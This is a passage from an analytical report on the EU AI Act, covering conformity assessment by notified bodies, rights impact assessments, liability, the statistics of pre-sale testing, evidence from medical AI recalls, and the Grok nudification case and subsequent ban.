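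The objection is correct about an assessor who works like this, so supporters also ask for access. TÜV-Verband wrote that notified bodies generally need extensive access to the necessary data, including source code and training or validation data. The testing company BSI (2026) objected when the draft Digital Omnibus removed dataset testing from the assessment of AI in regulated products. Legislators kept dataset testing in the final text.

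Access lets an assessor check facts even where the law sets no threshold. The notified body could collect its own 2,000 applications, run the version about to go on sale on them, and compare the results with the file. It could replace a woman's name with a man's and see whether the score changes, or ask for the results of every earlier test. These checks could show that the true ratio is 0.62 instead of 0.70, or that the company ran three tests and reported one.

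Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that auditors should set their own metrics and criteria because auditing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". Even their lowest level includes tests that the auditors run themselves, which Annex VII does not guarantee.

The lack of agreed thresholds is harder to fix. A planned European standard, prEN 18285, would at least give assessors a common method. According to VDE, it will set out the stages of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement, and guidance on how detailed the assessment should be and what to sample. Two notified bodies would then examine the CV tool in much the same way, but they could still disagree about whether 0.70 is good enough.

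Assessors' experience might narrow that disagreement. An assessor that had tested ten hiring tools and found nine with ratios above 0.85 could ask the tenth company why its tool should be allowed a ratio of 0.65. A developer that knows only its own product cannot make this comparison. Notified bodies would have to test enough products and share enough of their findings to make such comparisons possible.

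The Commission could also require less than a full audit. Article 43(6) allows it to apply only parts of Annex VII, so it could choose the provisions on data access and extra tests and leave the provider to check its own quality management system. This would be cheaper for a small company. To guarantee at least one independent test, though, the EU would also have to change Annex VII. The Commission may update that annex in light of technical progress, but it is doubtful whether this power covers a new duty to test, so the change might need another amendment to the Act.

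## The case for controlling AI in use instead of certifying it beforehand

Even if a notified body collected its own applications, tested the CV tool thoroughly and found nothing wrong, it would finish its work before any employer had used the tool on a real applicant. Several legal scholars think the harms that matter most arise later, when a particular organisation uses a system on particular people, and they want the law to focus more on that stage.

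Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. They argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two, and in another version of the article they warn that it may deliver too little of both. Ahern (2025), citing their work in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, writes that giving rights the same weight as safety makes a provider's risk management considerably more complicated.

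### One tool, two employers

Two employers buy the same version of the CV tool. The first uses the scores to decide which applications to read first, and its recruiters then read all of them. The second rejects everyone below a certain score. The technical file and test results are the same in both cases, but if a woman's score is wrongly low, the first employer will probably still consider her application fairly, while the second will probably reject it because of the score.

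Smuha and Yeung (2025) argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that people can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals or machinery, but whether someone has infringed a right depends on the scope of that right and on the local context. They object that the Commission chose to regulate AI like a stand-alone product, such as a toy, when it is often part of a larger arrangement of people and institutions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues similarly that product safety can help but will never be enough.

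The problem grows with the number of possible uses. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* notes that product safety rules work for products with a single purpose, but people can adapt a large language model to an almost unlimited range of purposes.

The CV company can foresee that some employers will reject applicants by score alone. But it can only design against such use or warn about it, and it won't be there to stop a recruiter who ignores the warning.

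The Commission's 2021 draft placed few duties on deployers. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) found it strange that the draft gave deployers no direct duty of human oversight. Deployers only had to follow the provider's instructions, so if those required little oversight, little was owed. A leaked earlier version had required that the people overseeing a system could disregard it without fear of negative consequences. Article 26 of the final Act goes part of the way by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention protection from reprisals, which may matter more than training to someone like a junior recruiter overseeing a hiring system.

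### Acceptable risk and individual rights

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand because of her sex. Among 500,000 applicants, that is 500 women. In equality law, each of them has her own complaint, and an employer cannot answer it by pointing to the 499,500 people it treated correctly. An engineer used to failure rates might still consider this a good result. Smuha and Yeung ask how a software firm could decide what level of such risk is acceptable, especially since the people who bear the risk may see it very differently.

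The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because rights also allow trade-offs. European law permits limits on most fundamental rights if they are necessary and proportionate. Courts also use statistics such as the shortlisting ratio of 0.70 in cases of indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group, and an employer can defend the practice if it has an objective justification. The stronger complaint is that under internal control the seller makes these trade-offs alone and in advance, whereas a court hears both sides about a decision that someone actually took.

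Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised a different part of the test, the draft's requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered this unworkable if read narrowly and preferred a standard of reasonableness. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks only as far as technically feasible, but it does not define "acceptable".

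### Value choices in technical standards

A provider that doesn't want to interpret such words itself will follow a harmonised standard. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore expected the real rule-making to take place in CEN and CENELEC. They argue that even a technical safety standard involves judgements about how much risk is tolerable, and that those judgements are harder to defend when they concern discrimination or access to benefits.

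The people affected by technical standards have little say in them. Consumer groups lack the money and staff to follow the committees that write the standards, and most other affected groups have no experience of standard-setting. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards. Smuha and Yeung add that the committees consist mainly of engineers and computer scientists, who rarely know how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified. CENELEC's rules also require a standard to contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", which suits brake tests better than judgements about dignity or fair treatment.

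In its summary of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares standards to a pressure valve. A company that meets the state of the art can say it has reduced a risk as far as possible, but the practices of large technology companies largely shape what counts as state of the art.

A 1958 constitutional doctrine also bars EU institutions from handing broad discretionary powers to private bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the AI Act could expose the whole system of harmonised standards to a challenge on this ground, because the Act's standards deal so openly with rights.

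How much this critique matters depends on what the final standards contain. If the accuracy standard sets no limit, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the committee will have left the most important value choice to the CV company. For a public body to make that choice instead, legislators or the Commission would have to set limits, which they have avoided so far.

### When a system stops being the one assessed

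A conformity assessment is useful only as long as the system in use is still the one that was assessed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) therefore applies to AI the old philosophical question of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

Ferrario's example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. It passes its tests, but an outbreak of respiratory disease then brings in many more elderly patients than the training data contained. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the provider doesn't supervise. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree, and some no longer trust it. The provider has licensed the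 system to twelve institutions, so the disagreement matters well beyond one hospital.

Ferrario proposes to identify an AI system by three things:

- its function, such as sorting patients by urgency
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements it has to meet to work properly in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness
- its trustworthiness level, a measure of how well it meets those requirements at a given time

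A system stays the same over time only if all three do. In the hospital, the new fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, and the retraining probably reflects a drop in the level. Unless the provider planned for these changes, the system is no longer the one that was assessed, even though its name and accuracy are unchanged.

The Act's rule on substantial modification follows a similar logic but does not specify how to measure the level. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted in 2021 that so many learning systems should benefit from the exemption for changes described in advance. Ferrario considers it practically impossible to anticipate every permissible change, particularly for generative AI.

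To make the level measurable, Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one indicator with a few broad bands. Small fluctuations would stay within a band, which would avoid constant false alarms, and a fall to a lower band would be a reason to consider a new assessment. But a combined score can hide an important harm. If the CV tool became more accurate while the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the score might barely change. Setting a separate minimum for each quality would prevent this.

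### Bans and permits for particular uses

The Act already has rules on how AI is used that apply whatever the product's test results. The strictest are the bans in Article 5. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but generally allows the same software in a shop, where it counts as high-risk. Breaching the bans carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

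A ban makes most sense where the idea behind a product is unsound. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite a research review that concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. The emotion recognition software that Autischer and colleagues rebuilt met their criteria for reliability and fairness, but meeting such criteria cannot show that a face reveals what a person feels.

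Bans also have to describe the forbidden conduct precisely enough to cover it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the draft ban on manipulation would cover almost nothing, because it required intent, which few vendors would admit to. The final text also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour. In 2026 legislators added the ban on AI-made intimate images.

Article 5 takes a different approach to live facial recognition by the police. It allows it only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing victim, and normally only after a court or an independent authority has approved the particular use. This is much closer to how rights law works than certification is. But Smuha and Yeung fear that once a city has installed the cameras, the police will find more and more reasons to use them.

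Member states have limited room to add their own restrictions, because the Act aims for uniform rules across the EU. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that it might even prevent member states from regulating systems on which the Act imposes no requirements. The final Act does let them keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

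Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This assessment still comes before any harm, but the deployer carries it out for its own circumstances.

A public hospital that wants to use the CV tool to hire nurses would have to describe where in its recruitment process it will use the tool, for how long and how often. It would also have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer, and explain who will oversee the tool and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results but doesn't need the authority's approval. If the circumstances change, it must update the assessment.

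The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt, so an employer that rejects everyone below a certain score does not have to write down how this might affect applicants.

In November 2026, the Commission published a draft template, which the AI Office prepared with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Uuk reports that it follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a notice explaining who must carry out the assessment and when. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission will turn it into an automated online tool. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the duty applies from 2 December 2027.

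Smuha and Yeung expect the automated tool to encourage box-ticking. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, calls designing a method for identifying and assessing risks to rights the Act's "elephant in the room". A form that follows the article's list will not provide such a method by itself. It could still help if filling it in makes the hospital's managers notice, before they start, that nobody has time to read the rejected applications.

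### Monitoring, incident reports and inspections

The provider's post-market monitoring relies partly on deployers, who must monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of discrimination in hiring could qualify, but the provider can report it only if someone notices it.

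Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why a customer may not look very hard. A seller decides how easily others can audit its product and how much it will do to prevent harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. If switching to a competitor is expensive, evidence of a fault is less useful to the customer, so it monitors less. Fines depend on evidence, so the seller also has less reason to prevent harm. In simplified form:

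*prevention = (size of the fine ÷ cost of prevention) × (exposure through the seller's and customer's evidence + exposure through independent audits)*

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the first fraction equals 1 and the probability of harm is 0.60 if the seller does nothing. When switching is very expensive, prevention lowers that probability by only 0.23, to 0.37. Cheaper switching reduces it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audit rights reduces it to zero. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the changes is meaningful. In the first two cases, the seller satisfies every visible requirement but prevents too little harm, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

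If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 obliges the authority to require measures that remove the risk. The CV company could therefore pass its assessment and still have to change its tool because of how employers use it.

Smuha and Yeung consider the authorities too reactive, because the authorities evaluate a system only when they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. General EU law on market surveillance also requires checks on an adequate scale, so authorities need not wait for harm to come to light, but they need staff to carry out those checks. In 2021 the Commission estimated that enforcing the whole Act would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time posts at member state level. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this dangerously optimistic. Supervising use also takes more work than supervising products,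 because several hundred customers may each use the same hiring tool differently.

### Complaints

The 2021 draft gave affected people no right to complain to an authority. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this would remove the public pressure on regulators that has been important in data protection, where complaints led to major court rulings that cautious regulators might never have sought. They suggested learning from the EU's 2010 Timber Regulation, under which authorities should try to carry out checks when outsiders raise substantiated concerns.

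The final Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that somebody has infringed it. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision on it. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly affects them. A rejected applicant could ask what part the tool's score played in the decision. The answer would concern only her own case, so she wouldn't learn that the tool shortlists 21% of women and 30% of men.

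### Liability

Liability means that whoever causes harm may have to pay for it. In Burnat and Davidson's model, payments that depend on the harm itself encourage prevention even where the seller controls most of the evidence a regulator would need. In practice, victims still have to prove their claims, and EU law makes this much easier for some harms than for others.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. This could have helped victims of discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

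The 2024 Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

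The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. A worker hit by an AI-controlled forklift could rely on it, but a woman the CV tool rejects because of her sex generally could not, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not create liability by themselves. She would have to use equality law, mainly against the employer. Liability is therefore weakest for the harms to rights that led these scholars to criticise the product model.

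### Replies to the critics

One objection to monitoring, complaints and liability is that they take effect after people may already have been hurt. A court can compensate an injured forklift driver but cannot undo the injury. Ahern presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology becomes harder to regulate once society and the economy depend on it. If three hundred employers have built their recruitment around a tool, an authority will hesitate to withdraw it. The objection is largely irrelevant to bans and impact assessments because they apply before use.

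Victims may also not know that AI was involved. The Act reduces this problem by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. But people who are told that an employer used such a system may still not know whether it was unfair.

Control in use also depends on logs and tests from before the sale. An investigator can't tell whether the shortlisting ratio has worsened, for example, without knowing what it was at the start. This is partly why the Act combines both kinds of control, and why replacing one with the other would weaken the one that remained.

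### What the critics would keep

None of these scholars proposes abolishing assessment before sale. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found "many sensible elements" in the draft, including a public database and different requirements for different levels of risk. Almada and Petit suggest adjustments to the Act, and Ferrario wants providers to describe their systems' purposes and performance more precisely so that later changes are easier to judge.

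Smuha and Yeung are the most pessimistic, but they call the Act's technical requirements welcome as far as they go. They criticise the lack of independent checks before sale, and contrast the Act with EU pharmaceutical law, which requires a public authority to approve a medicine first. They would therefore agree with much of the case for outside assessors, but they doubt that any assessor can certify in advance that an AI system will respect rights. To protect rights, they expect to rely more on laws that already apply to the use of AI, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights.

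## Whether checks before sale find the harms that later occur

No provider has to carry out a high-risk assessment under the AI Act before December 2027, so nobody can yet count the harms that these assessments prevent or miss. All the evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it is simple arithmetic about how much a test can show, and most of the rest comes from medical AI, which has needed a CE mark for years. Another source is the case of Grok, a chatbot that people used to undress strangers in photographs and that no conformity assessment covered.

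### How much a clean test result shows

If the CV company tests its tool on 3,000 applications and finds no serious error, it has evidence that serious errors are uncommon, but not that they practically never happen.

If the tool fails on a share *p* of applications and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* tests succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence. That rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

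For 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If employers use the tool on a million applications, that test result is compatible with anything from no failures to about 1,000. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that 3,000 tests reveal a fault at least once.

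| How often the fault occurs | Chance that 3,000 tests reveal it | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 |

A test of this size almost always finds common faults but usually misses rare ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the harm is. A system that ranked only ten CVs in a million badly would have an excellent record, but if ten emergency stops in a million failed, ten workers could be injured.

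The limit is also much looser for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 test applicants have had a long career break, and the tool passes every test on them, it could still wrongly reject one in twenty such applicants (3/60). The tests also have to be independent. If the company rewords 100 real CVs 30 times each, it has far less evidence than from 3,000 separate applications, because a tool that handles one version well will probably handle the others too.

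A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to roughly 1,600 in a million. If the company repaired the fault and the tool then passed the same tests, that would not restore the old limit, because the company would have adjusted the tool to those cases. It would have to test the tool on new ones.

### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three applies only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. If one in ten real applicants has a foreign degree and the test set contains no such applicants, the tool could pass all 3,000 tests and still reject every applicant with a foreign degree. That would be 100,000 people in a million, a hundred times the limit the rule seems to guarantee. Another 30,000 tests without such applicants would not reveal the problem.

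The AI Act requires representative data partly for this reason. But the provider has to predict who the system will be used on, and its customers may later use it on other people.

The arithmetic applies to accidental failures that happen at a steady rate, but someone trying to defeat a system will keep looking for a request that produces a forbidden output, and can then repeat it and tell others. A filter that stopped all of 3,000 ordinary requests might fail every time against one clever wording. Testers can look for such wordings themselves, which is the purpose of red teaming, but if they find none, they cannot calculate from that result a limit on what users will find.

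### Published evidence on CE-marked medical AI

Software that reads medical scans is the closest comparison to the AI Act's outside assessments. Most of it now needs a certificate from a notified body, although manufacturers probably assessed some of the older products themselves.

van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, collected 100 CE-marked AI products from 54 companies and searched for research on them. For 64 of the products, they found no peer-reviewed evidence that the product worked. A follow-up by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, covered 173 products from 90 companies and research published up to March 2023. By then, 66% of products had at least one peer-reviewed paper.

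Both teams sorted the papers into levels by what each one measured. At the lower levels, researchers check whether the software runs reliably and gives accurate answers. At the higher levels, they examine whether it improves radiologists' diagnoses, changes treatment, helps patients or saves money.

| Strongest published evidence | 100 products in 2020 | 173 products in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% |
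| Technical performance or accuracy | 18% | 35% |
| Effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |

The standard for the last row is a little loose. A paper counts if it shows that radiologists read scans better with the software than without it, even if it doesn't show that any patient was better off.

The quality of the research improved less than its quantity. More studies used data from several hospitals, but only 45% of the newer studies were independent of the company selling the product, down from 49%. The share that followed patients forward in time instead of using old scans also fell, to 16%. Neither decline was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. Of the 85 products that appeared in both reviews, 81% had at least one paper by 2023, up from 39%, so for many of them the research was published after they went on sale.

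These figures show that little evidence is public, but they don't show harm. EU law requires manufacturers to have clinical evidence for the CE mark, but Antonissen and colleagues point out that this evidence isn't public. A hospital deciding whether to buy a product with no published papers therefore can't easily tell whether the confidential evidence is excellent or poor. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, which examined 14 certified products in the second-highest risk class, also describes a lack of transparency.

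*ESR Essentials*, radiology guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test AI tools on their own data "beyond CE-marking" to check that performance matches the seller's claims.

### Recalls in the United States

Recalls come closer to showing real faults, and the best figures on them come from the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical AI through its 510(k) procedure, which doesn't require the manufacturer to test the device on patients first.

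Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls, covering 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, so many of the faults were probably already present at clearance.

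Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from companies listed on the stock market had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies' devices may also be used in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. The two samples overlap heavily, so the second result only weakly confirms the first.

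The threefold gap also shrinks in a model that adjusts for other differences between devices. For example, devices that combine software with hardware were much more likely to be recalled than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). For a typical combined device with no reported safety problems, the model estimates the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, but these data can't establish how many.

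Having a study is only a minimal standard. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 43 recalls, reports that 13 of the recalled devices had a clinical study and that only four of those studies came with details of their design.

Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices was usage, meaning that people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected. Problems with the software's operation and output came next. An assessor who tests only the software will probably miss usage problems, though a trial with nurses or radiologists might reveal some.

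Monitoring after sale had gaps too. The researchers searched the FDA's problem reports and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found neither a report nor a notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The European notices concerned 39 devices in all.

A recall shows that a device had a fault worth correcting, but not that the fault injured anyone. A device that was never recalled may also have faults that nobody has noticed.

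### The same systems before and after deployment

Following a system from its tests into daily use is the most direct way to see what validation misses. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation this way for 18 to 24 months. All four had met their acceptance criteria beforehand, and nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds during the study.

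The table gives two measures, ranking and calibration slope. Ranking is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and falls below 1 when they are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low ones too low.

| System | Ranking: validation → after six months | Calibration slope: validation → after six months |
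|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support for outpatients | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

All four systems got worse. In the first two, the risk figures became inaccurate within months, while the ranking still looked almost normal. Such systems raise an alarm above a fixed level of risk, so inaccurate figures may give staff too many alarms or too few, even though the software has not changed since it passed.

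The decline was associated much more with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. For example, some laboratory values had not arrived when the system made its prediction, or staff had not finished their notes. Something similar could happen to the CV tool if an employer redesigned its application form and one field stopped reaching the software, and no test before the sale could have included the new form.

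Missing data are visible immediately, but it took up to eight weeks to learn whether some of the predictions were right. An assessor can't foresee how a hospital's routines will change, but can check before the sale that the system counts its missing inputs and warns someone when they increase.

The study covers only four anonymous systems in one organisation, and it measures performance, not injuries. Kopanitsa also left out systems that their owners retrained or adjusted during the period, so the results apply only to systems left unchanged, and well-maintained ones may perform better over time.

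Results are more mixed for software that detects bleeding in the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies. The share of bleeds that commercial systems detected was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation, or 77 more missed per 1,000 patients with a bleed. For epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, the drop was 13.4 points.

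Radiologists read the same scans, so they may have caught many of these bleeds. The hospitals also reached treatment decisions about 5 to 12 minutes sooner, depending on the system. Patients may therefore have benefited from the software even though it performed worse than it had in tests. However, the comparison is between different studies, so some of the gap in performance may come from differences in patients or methods.

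### Faults that testing did find

A list of failures after sale makes checks before sale look worse than they are, because the faults those checks catch rarely become public. A notified body that refuses a certificate tells the authorities and other notified bodies. A company that finds a fault itself can repair it without telling anyone.

Kopanitsa describes a study by Zech and colleagues of a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays. The model did well on data from its own hospital, but its performance varied widely elsewhere because it had learned to recognise features of particular hospitals that were unrelated to the disease. A notified body that insisted on data from a second hospital could find this kind of fault before a sale. Autischer and colleagues also found faults when they assessed emotion recognition software, and then repaired them.

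In other cases, a suitable test existed but was run too late. Many American hospitals had already adopted a sepsis warning system from the health records company Epic when outside researchers found that it was poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients. The researchers could have run much the same evaluation before then if they had had access.

Regulatory sandboxes should produce more examples, since an authority watches while a company tests its system. But Ahern notes a shortage of research on whether sandboxes work. The existing evidence comes mainly from financial technology, where the United Kingdom opened the first sandbox in 2016 and 19 EU countries have followed. Researchers have linked these sandboxes to higher investment, and policymakers report mixed effects on competition. Neither result measures how many faults the supervisors found. The authorities that run the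 AI sandboxes could provide this information with fairly little effort by publishing, without company names, what participants had to change before they could sell their systems.

The Medical Devices Regulation may have kept some weak products off the market, though nobody knows how many. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new radiology products in 2020 but only four in 2022, and attribute the fall partly to the stricter rules and partly to a saturated market.

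### Grok and the undressing of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to alter it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how a few words were enough to undress children in photographs or place them in sexualised positions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on X this way (cited in Vergnolle, 2026).

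Grok's image editing did not require a conformity assessment before release. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and they would not have covered it anyway, because image editing is not among the purposes listed in Annex III and Grok is not part of a regulated product.

The fault was too common for 3,000 tests to miss. Ordinary users produced the images with simple requests, so a tester who tried the same requests before release would probably have produced them within minutes. But no rule required anyone to run such a test and hold the product back if it failed.

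X had other legal duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services and submit to audits. The Commission is investigating the case under that law, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. The episode supports both answers to some extent. The duty to assess risks did not prevent the harm, but it left the platform much freedom to decide what to test and what to do about the results.

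### The ban on AI-made intimate images

Legislators responded with a ban on nudification apps instead of a new assessment. The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, in the same package that postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Unlike the high-risk duties, the ban also covers systems that were already on the market.

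Apps made to undress people in images without their consent are the easy cases, since nobody may sell them. For general tools like Grok, the European Union's amending regulation requires safeguards if the forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, and the provider must also correct any misuse it observes or others report. A user who deliberately makes such images breaks the law regardless of the safeguards.

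The regulation doesn't define "reliably" with a number, and a clean test doesn't rule out failures. If a provider's filter blocks all of 3,000 test attempts, up to one attempt in a thousand might still succeed. On a platform where users make a million attempts, that could mean 1,000 images, and more if users find a way around the filter that the testers did not think of. The duty to correct misuse after release partly makes up for this, because the provider has to respond once such a method becomes known, but the correction doesn't help victims of the first images.

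Testing these filters also carries a legal risk, because a tester who gets past one may have created illegal material. For child sexual abuse material, the recitals list legitimate red teaming among the activities that a defence in national law can protect. Where national law offers no such defence, a company may hesitate to test its filter thoroughly.

Enforcement is uneven. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). This matters most for small undressing apps, because Grok would probably fall to the AI Office, which supervises AI built into very large platforms. For such systems, the regulation treats the platform's own risk assessment and audits under the Digital Services Act as the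 starting point, but the AI Office can still investigate and punish violations of the ban.

A second rule, which took effect on the same day, requires providers of older generative systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The mark may help platforms find and remove fake images, but it does little for someone whose classmates have already seen such an image of them.

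### Which harms a check can catch

Harms fall into three rough groups, depending on what an assessor could have known before the sale and whether the law required anyone to check for them.

| | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks can find them | A hiring tool that shortlists far fewer women; scan software that fails on another hospital's images; logs that don't record the scores | The fault is common, already present, and visible to anyone who tests with suitable data |
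| Checks can miss them | An error in one case in 100,000; errors that affect a small group; decline after a hospital changes its routines; a new trick for getting past a filter | The fault is too rare for the test, or depends on people and conditions that the test did not include |
| Outside their scope | Image editing by a general chatbot; a hiring tool that was on sale before December 2027 and hasn't changed much since; an employer's decision to reject everyone below a certain score | The law requires no assessment, or the harm comes from a decision that the provider does not control |

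The first group depends on the assessor actually running tests, which neither internal control nor Annex VII guarantees.

Providers can find some of the later harms before sale by running larger tests, including more people from small groups, and trying the system with its real users. This quickly gets expensive for rare faults, because showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests without a failure. Beyond some point, spending on monitoring will probably prevent more harm than spending on more tests.

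Testing does not help with the third group unless the law changes or someone other than the provider acts. Legislators changed the law on intimate images only after thousands of people had become victims. The employer's decision has to be addressed while the system is in use, through tools such as equality law, complaints and inspections.

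## Whether an assessor paid by the developer can be independent

The company that sells face identification software to football stadiums chooses its notified body under Annex VII and pays the fees. If the software passes, the notified body can expect the company to pay for periodic audits, assessments of changes and, within four years, a renewal of the certificate. The company may take its next product to another notified body if this one refuses the certificate.

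A notified body can charge for the first assessment whatever the result, so it loses little money by refusing one certificate. It could lose much more by gaining a reputation for strictness, because companies that can choose their assessor have reason to prefer a lenient one. Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, since the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison between an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

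Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to providers. But a notified body also has reasons to be strict, since it could lose its designation, damage its reputation or be held liable in court. The AI Act is meant to strengthen those reasons, though providers still pay for the assessments.

### The safeguards in Articles 31 to 38

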